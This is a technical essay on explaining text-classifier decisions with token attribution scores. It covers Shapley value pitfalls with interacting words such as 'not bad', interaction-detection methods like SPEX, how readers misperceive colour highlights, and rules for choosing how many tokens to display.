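Suppose the opening "I" of a review holds 4% of the attribution, and its share in the 19 classifiers ranges from 1% to 7%. The method gives this word about 4% even when the word means nothing, so its score is unexplained, and neither the text nor the colouring of a display should present it as a small reason for the decision. The word may still have had an effect, because other words that carry the same information can hide it. Removing the word, both alone and together with likely substitutes, can help show whether it did.

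Bogaert and colleagues needed about eight minutes to train each copy of their small classifier on a single graphics processor, so training 19 would take around two and a half hours. This procedure is usually impractical for a large language model. An auditor with access to the weights can randomise the final layers instead, as Zafar and colleagues did, but real evidence may remain in the lower layers and make the null range too wide. An auditor who can see only the model's answers can measure their chance variation but can't rule out the other two sources of weak scores.

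## Interactions between tokens and the limits of exact scores

A token with a small score can be indispensable even when a method computes that score exactly, without noise, because the token's effect may depend on another token.

### An indispensable word with a weak score

Suppose a classifier gives an empty text log-odds of −0.5 and labels a text positive if its log-odds are above zero. "Not" alone adds 0, "bad" alone adds −2, and both together add 1. "Not bad" therefore has log-odds of 0.5, and the classifier labels it positive.

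"Not" contributes 0 if it is added first and 3 if it is added after "bad", so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. "Bad" contributes −2 if it is added first and 1 if it is added after "not", so its value is −0.5. These values are exact, and by this measure "bad" is weak evidence against the decision. But removing "bad" leaves only "not", which lowers the log-odds to −0.5 and makes the decision negative.

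If "bad" alone added −1, its two contributions would be −1 and 1, and its Shapley value would be exactly zero, even though removing it would still turn the decision negative. More samples would not reveal its role, because the true score is zero. Small scores can be noise, but dropping them can also discard a token that the decision depends on.

Leave-one-out does better here, scoring "not" at 3 and "bad" at 1, but it fails on redundant words such as "loved" and "superb". *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a more natural example, "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the classifier's score negative. Methods that score single words gave both "never" and "fails" positive attributions, but a reader can't see from them that the praise comes from the combination.

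### What additive scores cannot reveal

A second classifier adds 1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad" to the same starting value. It has the same Shapley values as the first classifier and gives the same outputs for the full and empty texts.

| Words kept | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "not" | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| "bad" | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| "not bad" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

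Removing "bad" makes the first classifier's decision negative and the second's more positive. Someone who sees only the two Shapley values can't tell which will happen.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result. It covers methods whose scores add up to the change in output from the baseline and that, in a model without interactions, give each feature the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients are two such methods. For any score and any way the output might respond to small changes in a feature, a sufficiently rich class of models, such as neural networks, contains one with exactly that score and response. So without further assumptions, inferring the model's response from the score isn't guaranteed to beat random guessing.

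The scores also depend on the baseline, which may be far from the input. Suppose a model has one feature and outputs 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The feature's score is 1 whether the output near the input is rising, flat or falling. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that changing it has no effect. Plain gradients do show how small enough changes to the input affect the output. The zero gradient that Sundararajan and colleagues treated as a failure correctly shows that a slight change would have no effect.

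The theorem doesn't establish how often the problem arises in trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

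None of these tests used text. The theorem applies only to features that can take more than a few values, so it doesn't directly cover tokens that are either present or masked. The two classifiers above show that the same problem still occurs with such tokens when they interact.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering the question directly by running the model on altered inputs. In one of their examples, which has ten numerical features, this takes about 20,000 runs. Checking whether removing one token changes the decision takes a single run, so there is little reason to infer the answer from a Shapley value.

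### When irrelevant features outrank relevant ones

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) argues that exact Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order. It describes a model with two features, each either 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. Otherwise, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second feature.

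For an input with both features at 1, the first feature determines the output and the second makes no difference. The Shapley calculation uses the model's average output when some features are fixed and the others vary. This average is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with the first feature fixed, 1.25 with the second fixed and 1 with both fixed. The first feature therefore contributes 0.25 when it is fixed first and −0.25 when it is fixed second, so its score, the average of the two, is zero. The second feature's score is 0.25.

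To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) tested every non-constant yes/no function of four yes/no features in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one input.

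The rates are lower when one counts inputs instead of functions. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for about 10% of inputs, and had the highest absolute score for 0.16%. A relevant feature scored exactly zero for 4%. These rates don't apply to trained text classifiers, because those are not random picks from all possible functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes/no features.

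One of Marques-Silva and Huang's examples also suggests a defence of the scores. The output is 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. For an input of four zeros, the output is 0 because the last three features are 0, and the first is irrelevant. Yet the first has the largest absolute score, 0.172, while the others get −0.120 each. Learning that the first feature is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, so its score measures a real effect, though not whether the feature helps guarantee the decision.

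The critics later took a similar view. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) attributes the flaws to the value function, which assigns a number to each set of features, and not to the Shapley formula, which divides up the credit. *The Explanation Game* (2025) also attributes them solely to the choice of value function. The proposed replacement gives a set the value 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction, and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-feature example, the first feature then scores 1 and the second 0. The replacement comes from the same research group as the criticism, but this arithmetic is easy to check.

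Proving that a few words guarantee a text classifier's decision would mean testing every possible replacement for the other words, which is impractical. The tool nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs. Létoffé and colleagues' 2026 overview compares its top five features with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and on images of handwritten digits. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.84 for iris flower measurements, below 0.1 for another tabular dataset and zero for the digits. The overview describes this as essentially no correlation, which doesn't fit the iris result.

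A simpler version for text tests only whether the decision stays the same when all other tokens are masked. "Not" and "bad" then get ½ each, so neither indispensable token scores zero. But "dull" and "tedious" also got ½ each under the "or" rule, so the equal scores still don't show that the decision requires both "not" and "bad".

### Two scores for each token

In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024), Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues argue that a single score per token is a poor fit for transformers, the networks behind BERT and most current language models. An additive model gives each token a fixed weight and sums the weights. If "perfect" adds 1.5 to the log-odds, "perfect perfect" must add 3.

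A transformer can't do this, according to their proof. Its attention weights sum to 1, so each attention layer outputs a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. If all the tokens are the same, their vectors are identical, and the average is the same however many there are. The next layer then receives identical vectors too, so adding layers doesn't help. So the output for "perfect" repeated ten times must equal the output for "perfect" once.

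The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each token's position in the text. With them, a transformer could in theory detect the text's length, but Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't learn to undo the averaging for all possible texts. They trained unmodified transformers on artificial texts whose true log-odds were additive. The transformers' output hardly changed with the number of times "perfect" was repeated, while simple networks without attention learned the pattern well.

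This is weaker evidence against explanations of a single text than it may seem. Masking doesn't change the number of positions, so an average over them is a sum divided by a constant. A transformer could therefore be additive over all the masked copies of one review. Whether a trained classifier comes close to this has to be tested.

Leemann and colleagues propose a model called SLALOM that gives each token a value $v_i$ and an importance $s_i$. The log-odds for a text are

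$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

A token's value is the output it would produce alone, and its importance determines its weight relative to the other tokens. Suppose "the" has a value of 1 and an importance of −3, while "awful" has a value of −2 and an importance of 1. Then "the" gets only 1.8% of the weight, and the two words together produce an output of −1.95. In a real film review, SLALOM also gave "the" a positive value and very little importance.

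Leemann and colleagues tested the scores by removing up to ten random tokens from a text and using the scores to predict the change in the output. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next-best method. Its advantage was smaller for ranking tokens. When they combined the two numbers into one score and added tokens back in ranked order, SLALOM did about as well as SHAP.

SLALOM can't represent "not bad", however, because its output is a weighted average of the token values and must lie between them. "Not" alone scores −0.5 and "bad" alone scores −2.5, but together they score 0.5, which is outside that range. SLALOM describes how much each token influences the output relative to the others, and Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

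### Scoring pairs and larger groups

Other methods score combinations of tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes explanations that score single tokens, pairs of tokens, and spans, which are runs of neighbouring tokens. In its fact-checking example, the top single tokens might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but that list doesn't show that "Rodney" in the claim matches "Rodney" in the evidence. A pair explanation gives this match its own score, in a table with a row and a column for every token. A span explanation can connect whole phrases.

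Interactions between tokens are hard to find because there are so many combinations to test. A 179-token review has 939,929 groups of three tokens. Methods that test every combination up to a certain size can handle only about 20 features, according to Kang and colleagues. SPEX avoids testing every combination by assuming that only a few have a large effect.

SPEX describes the classifier's output on masked copies of a text with a Fourier transform, which gives a coefficient $F(T)$ to every set of tokens $T$. If $S$ is the set of tokens that remain, the output is

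$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T).$$

Each set's coefficient is added if an even number of its tokens remain and subtracted if the number is odd. In the first "not bad" classifier, the coefficients are −0.75 for "not", 0.25 for "bad" and 0.75 for the pair. The second has the same coefficients for the single words but zero for the pair. A conversion formula in *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two classifiers have the same Shapley values because these depend only on the coefficients of sets with an odd number of tokens.

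SPEX finds the large coefficients with error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. It chooses the masks so that the changes in output identify the important sets of tokens. For 100 tokens and interactions among up to five of them, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model.

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX. It masks random words, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the model's output, and calculates the coefficients from the trees. This works because interactions tend to be hierarchical. In tests on sentiment and image captioning, when a set of inputs had one of the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one input did too. This is mildly reassuring for single-token scores, since a token in a strong interaction will usually have some effect of its own.

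Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with a linear model that has one weight per feature. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for masked inputs about 15% to 25% better. But the random masks remove about half the words, so some of the interactions may reflect how the classifier reacts to heavily masked text. ProxySPEX also does worse when interactions are not hierarchical.

### Few interactions or few tokens?

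For film reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 coefficients predicted the output as well as the full set from the trees, though even the shortest of these reviews has more than $10^{77}$ possible sets of words. This supports the premise that few interactions matter, but it is much weaker evidence of how many tokens matter.

A set of 200 coefficients could come entirely from the same eight tokens, which have 255 non-empty combinations, or from 200 different tokens with no interactions. Redundancy also makes the count harder to interpret. A classifier that labels a review negative if it contains any of five complaints follows a simple rule, but its Fourier transform has 32 coefficients. Anyone using such results to support a short list should therefore count the distinct tokens in the large coefficients and test whether those tokens are enough to produce the decision.

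Interactions also mean that a short list sometimes needs more than one token to give a single reason. For example, "not bad" is one positive reason made of two tokens, and a list that keeps only "not" would leave a negative text.

### Comparing joint and single effects

A simple check for interactions compares the effect of removing a group of tokens with the sum of the effects of removing each token alone. For a pair, this takes four runs: the full text, the text without the first token, without the second, and without both. The table uses log-odds for the film review and the first "not bad" classifier.

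| Pair | Effect of removing each alone | Sum | Effect of removing both | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "acting", "throughout" | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Separate effects |
| "loved", "superb" | 0 and 0 | 0 | 4 | Redundant |
| "not", "bad" | 3 and 1 | 4 | 1 | Each needs the other |

If removing two tokens that support the decision has a larger effect than the sum of removing each alone, this suggests that they are redundant. If the joint effect is smaller than the sum, at least part of one token's influence depends on the other.

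The check should use log-odds where possible. The classifier adds the contributions of "acting" and "throughout", but in probabilities the two would seem to interact, because their single effects sum to 0.054 and their joint effect is 0.062. Random pairs from the same text are again a useful comparison.

Checking all pairs among ten tokens takes 56 runs. The ten should include tokens with high leave-one-out scores, which can reveal a word like "bad", and tokens with high Shapley values, which can reveal a word like "superb". A token can still score low on both measures if it belongs to a redundant phrase, for example when a review says "not bad" and later "not terrible".

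The same comparison can test all the low-scoring tokens at once. If removing each one alone changes almost nothing but removing them together changes the decision, their low scores don't justify ignoring them as a group. In a group of more than two tokens, the tokens may still interact even if their individual effects add up to the joint effect, because redundancy in one pair can cancel out dependence in another.

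## Choosing where to cut the list and how to display it

Readers usually see a ranking as a few coloured words. Even if the ranking was carefully tested, the choice of how many words to colour and how strongly can mislead them, because people don't read shades of colour as a neutral scale.

### How people read coloured text

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in red. A darker shade was supposed to mean that the word mattered more to a sentiment classifier. The participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so the study could separate the effect of a word's shade from the effects of its other properties.

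The shade had by far the largest effect, but words with the same shade still got different ratings. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word fills a larger coloured box, and then fell. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and strongly positive or negative words got higher ones, which suggests that people's own opinions of what matters influenced their ratings. People also rated a word as less important if other words in its sentence were darker. Ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences.

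A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the upward drift and the effects of word length and sentence length. A third, with 60 participants and real scores from integrated gradients, confirmed the effects of word length and of a word's rank within its sentence. Only the word-length distortion appeared in all three studies.

Some participants also treated the palest shades as no colour. Pale shading therefore acts as a hidden cut-off, which may differ between readers.

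The third study tested two remedies. One adjusted the shades to counteract the errors that the first study predicted. This removed the upward drift, but replaced the word-length effect with a different and equally serious one. The other used a bar chart that gave every word the same space. This eliminated the word-length effect, but most of the other distortions remained, including the effect of rank, which Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to reduce.

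The shading of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, analysed ratings from 100 people, of whom 64 saw random shades and 36 saw SHAP scores. With random shades, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, while a dark but unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important. The pattern differed for SHAP scores, so a correction based on one kind of score may not work for another.

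In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), which used medical documents, people reported less mental demand with coloured backgrounds than with no highlighting (37.2 against 46.1 on a workload questionnaire). But they rated their own performance higher without highlighting (61.6 against 55.3). Lower mental demand also doesn't show that people read the display correctly.

### Using one colour scale for all texts

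If software divides each text's scores by the largest score in that text, the top word always gets the darkest shade. A top word that scores 0.40 in one review then looks as important as a top word that scores 0.04 in another, while a word that scores 0.04 in the first review is almost white. A classifier trained on shuffled labels would produce equally vivid displays.

Jacovi and colleagues avoided this by dividing every SHAP score by 0.405, the largest in their whole dataset. A score of 0.04 then gets about a tenth of the full colour in any text. But a single extreme score can make everything else too pale. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024), which displays explanations of images, therefore uses the 99th percentile of the whole set instead of the maximum.

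A common scale makes sense only for scores from the same method. It also needs a visible legend or printed numbers, because without them readers compare each word with its neighbours.

### Rules for cutting the list

The simplest rule is to show a fixed number of tokens, k, such as five. The list is easy to read, and setting k in advance stops anyone from choosing the length that makes the explanation look best. But *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) points out that a fixed k can drop a token that scores almost the same as the last one shown, or include tokens far weaker than the rest. A fixed minimum score, such as 0.1, doesn't suit sentences of all lengths, because scores tend to be smaller in longer ones.

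*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) warns that a large k can also make methods appear to agree. On average, two random lists of two words from a ten-word text share 20% of their words, while two random lists of eight share 80%.

Kamp and colleagues propose choosing k separately for each text by looking for peaks. A token is a peak if it scores higher than both its neighbours and higher than the text's average. On e-SNLI, where the texts average 21 tokens, the rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens with a version of SHAP and 7.3 with integrated gradients, while people had marked about four. The rule needs no extra runs of the classifier, but it can never select two adjacent tokens, so it could not select both words of "not bad".

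Another option is to cut the list at the average number of words that people mark as evidence. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) used 3 tokens for film-review sentences (SST-2) and 9 for hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain). Lists of this length can be compared fairly with human highlights and are about as long as people seem to find natural. But the average doesn't measure how many tokens the classifier needs, and it isn't always based purely on human marking. For SST-2, it came from training texts that a language model had marked.

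When LIME and SHAP each selected nine tokens per post on HateXplain, their overlap with the words people had highlighted gave F1 scores of 0.290 and 0.276, compared with 0.293 for random selection. F1 combines the share of selected words that people had highlighted with the share of highlighted words that the method selected. These results show that a list about as long as a human explanation need not resemble one, but they are not evidence that LIME and SHAP are unfaithful to the classifier. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another on these posts.

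A cut by attribution share adds tokens, highest-scoring first, until they account for a set share of the total, say 80%. The list is sensibly short when the scores are concentrated and long when they are spread out, but it can become too long to be useful. If one token in a 179-token review holds 20% of the attribution and the others share the rest equally, reaching 80% takes 135 tokens. The rule also has every weakness of the scores, including their dependence on the output scale and the baseline.

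The removal tests can set the cut-off based on the classifier's behaviour. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, mask the top token, then the top two, and so on up to a limit, usually 20% of the text. They cut the list at the length that changes the output most when masked. Increasing the length in steps of 2% of the text, rather than one token at a time, was about seven times faster on long texts and gave similar results.

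They use the same idea to choose the best of six attribution methods for each text. The chosen lists had better comprehensiveness than those from any single method on all four datasets, but this is weak evidence because the selection favoured tokens whose removal had a large effect. The sufficiency results are more convincing because the selection didn't use that measure, and the chosen lists were significantly better in 18 of 24 comparisons.

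Choosing the k that changes the output most tends to favour long lists, because removing more supporting evidence usually causes a larger change. It seems better to set the required sufficiency and comprehensiveness in advance and take the smallest k that meets both, which takes two runs of the classifier for each k. The list should also do better than random sets of the same size, and it should stop earlier if the next token's score can't be statistically distinguished from noise.

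### Learning which tokens to show

Berman and colleagues train a second network to choose the tokens. For each token, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies the token's embedding. It is trained to preserve the correct classification on the masked text and to make the classifier's predictions uncertain on text masked the opposite way. Other terms in the training objective limit how much the mask reveals and encourage neighbouring tokens to have similar values.

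This approach tests the tokens together instead of adding up separate scores, and it is fast once the second network is trained. Training took almost 16 hours, but making masks for 103,638 texts then took 20 minutes. LIME took an average of 26 seconds per text for each classification task.

The experiment used DNA sequences of about 250 tokens, so the results may not apply to ordinary writing. The table shows accuracy averaged equally over the classes.

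| What the classifier received | Four broad groups of organisms | Genus |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 71.7% |
| Continuous mask | 98.4% | 69.9% |
| Mask rounded to show or hide | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| Opposite of the continuous mask | 46.7% | 5.7% |

The mask clearly favours useful tokens, but it doesn't select a short list. Rounding it kept the roughly 67% of tokens with values above 0.5, yet accuracy still fell sharply. The classifier had evidently been using tokens that the mask had weakened but not removed. Displaying the continuous mask as plain highlights would therefore leave out evidence behind the good result in the second row.

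The method produces readable blocks, about three per sequence on average. But because training rewards smooth masks, the blocks don't prove that the classifier itself processes the sequence in blocks.

### The film review under each rule

The table applies the rules to "I loved this film and the acting was superb throughout". The Shapley values are computed on log-odds, and the leave-one-out scores on probability. Where leave-one-out gives several words a score of zero, the last two rows break the tie in favour of "loved" and "superb".

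| Rule | Shapley ranking | Leave-one-out ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed k of 5 | "loved", "superb", "acting", "throughout" and a word with a score of zero | "acting", "throughout" and three words with scores of zero |
| SST-2 average, k of 3 | "loved", "superb", "acting" | "acting", "throughout" and a word with a score of zero |
| Peaks | "loved", "acting", "superb" | "acting", and "throughout" if the last word can be a peak |
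| 80% of the attribution | "loved", "superb" | "acting", "throughout" |
| 90% of the attribution | "loved", "superb", "acting" | "acting", "throughout" |
| Smallest k that keeps the decision | "loved" | "acting", "throughout", "loved" |
| Smallest k whose removal flips it | "loved", "superb" | "acting", "throughout", "loved", "superb" |

A cutoff of nine, the HateXplain average, would highlight almost the whole review. With Shapley values for probability instead of log-odds, the 90% cut would drop "acting" because the two strong words account for 91%.

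Only the removal tests reveal a problem with the leave-one-out ranking. The 80% and 90% cuts produce a list of two words, but the classifier labels those two words negative. The removal tests can't correct the order, but they lengthen the list until it includes the words that matter. The list chosen by Chrysostomou and Aletras' rule would depend on the limit. From the Shapley ranking, the rule would choose "loved" and "superb" with a limit of 20%, and all four scored words with a limit of 40%.

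A learned mask would need a different classifier, because Berman and colleagues require roughly equal class probabilities for an empty input. This classifier gives an empty review a 0.119 probability of being positive.

### Scoring sentences instead of tokens

For longer texts, scoring whole sentences avoids some of the problems with single words. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) computed SHAP scores by removing whole sentences. A text has far fewer sentences than tokens, so the same number of classifier runs gives more accurate estimates. They tested four models on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles with a promotional or neutral tone.

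They first repeated Zafar's earlier test with different random starting weights. For BERT on film reviews, the top quarter of sentences was identical in 53% of texts, while the top quarter of tokens was never identical. Sentences had the higher median overlap for every model on film reviews and medical abstracts, but tokens had the higher overlap for every model on Wikipedia articles. The second test compared scores with those from an "untrained" classifier, where lower overlap is better. Sentences overlapped less than tokens in 10 of 12 cases, but did worse than tokens with integrated gradients.

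Part of the gain comes from having fewer possible selections. In a text of four sentences, the top quarter is one sentence, so two random choices would be identical 25% of the time. Two random lists of 25 tokens from a text of 100 tokens would almost never be identical.

When Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on the same classifier, the median overlap between runs was 12 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens. This advantage depended on removing whole sentences to compute the scores. When they added up token scores instead, the sentence scores often varied more than the token scores did.

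They also asked crowdworkers to label texts that had no highlights, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. The highlights covered about 10% of each text.

| Highlights | Film reviews, accuracy | Wikipedia, accuracy | Wikipedia, average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% | 2,292 seconds |
| Words | 80% | 61% | 3,134 seconds |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% | 2,047 seconds |

The paper concludes that sentences are significantly more effective than words, but neither difference in accuracy between the two was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More worrying, people labelled the film reviews most accurately with no highlights. The experiment measured how well people labelled the texts, not how well they understood the classifier.

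Sentence scores can't show which word mattered. The film review is a single sentence, so its only score would be 4.8, which wouldn't explain the decision. A highlighted sentence could also hide that the classifier relied on an actor's name. For a long text, it makes sense to find the important sentences first and then test the tokens within them.

Some decisions may not suit highlights of either kind. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) studied the detection of fake reviews, which often use the same vocabulary as genuine ones. In its test, 166 people rated explanations written by a language model higher than highlighted words on understandability, satisfaction and perceived trust. The language model's prompts drew on interviews about how people judge reviews. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations are, so written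 explanations need a separate test of faithfulness.

### What to report with the list

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model and the output being explained, the unit that gets a score, the baseline, and what it means for a feature to be absent. It also includes the sampling method, the mathematical properties of the scores, the number of samples and the random seeds. The last three items are a check against a randomised model or randomised data, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the method's known weaknesses. Studies should also report any rescaling, clipping or recolouring.

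For a list of top tokens, this leaves two gaps. The checklist accepts a single measure of faithfulness, whereas a short list needs both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and it doesn't ask for a comparison with random tokens. A report on the film review could fill both gaps in a few lines:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Scores | Exact Shapley values for log-odds, compared with an empty text |
| Tokens | "loved" (+2) and "superb" (+2) |
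| Cut | k = 2, the smallest k whose removal flips the decision |
| Attribution share | 83% of the absolute attribution |
| Sufficiency | 0.062; 16 of the other 44 pairs do at least as well |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.711; no other pair exceeds 0.062 |
| Replacement | Deletion |
| Variation over seeds | None, because the scores are exact and the classifier has fixed rules |

For a trained classifier, the last line should report results from repeated runs of the attribution method separately from results after retraining. For example, both tokens might stay in the top two in all ten runs on the same classifier, but in only six of ten retrained copies. The replacement line should also list the results for a second replacement.

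Most people affected by a decision won't read such a table, but they can still read its main result in a plain sentence, such as "The classifier would call this review positive if it contained just one of the words 'loved' and 'superb', but negative if it contained neither."
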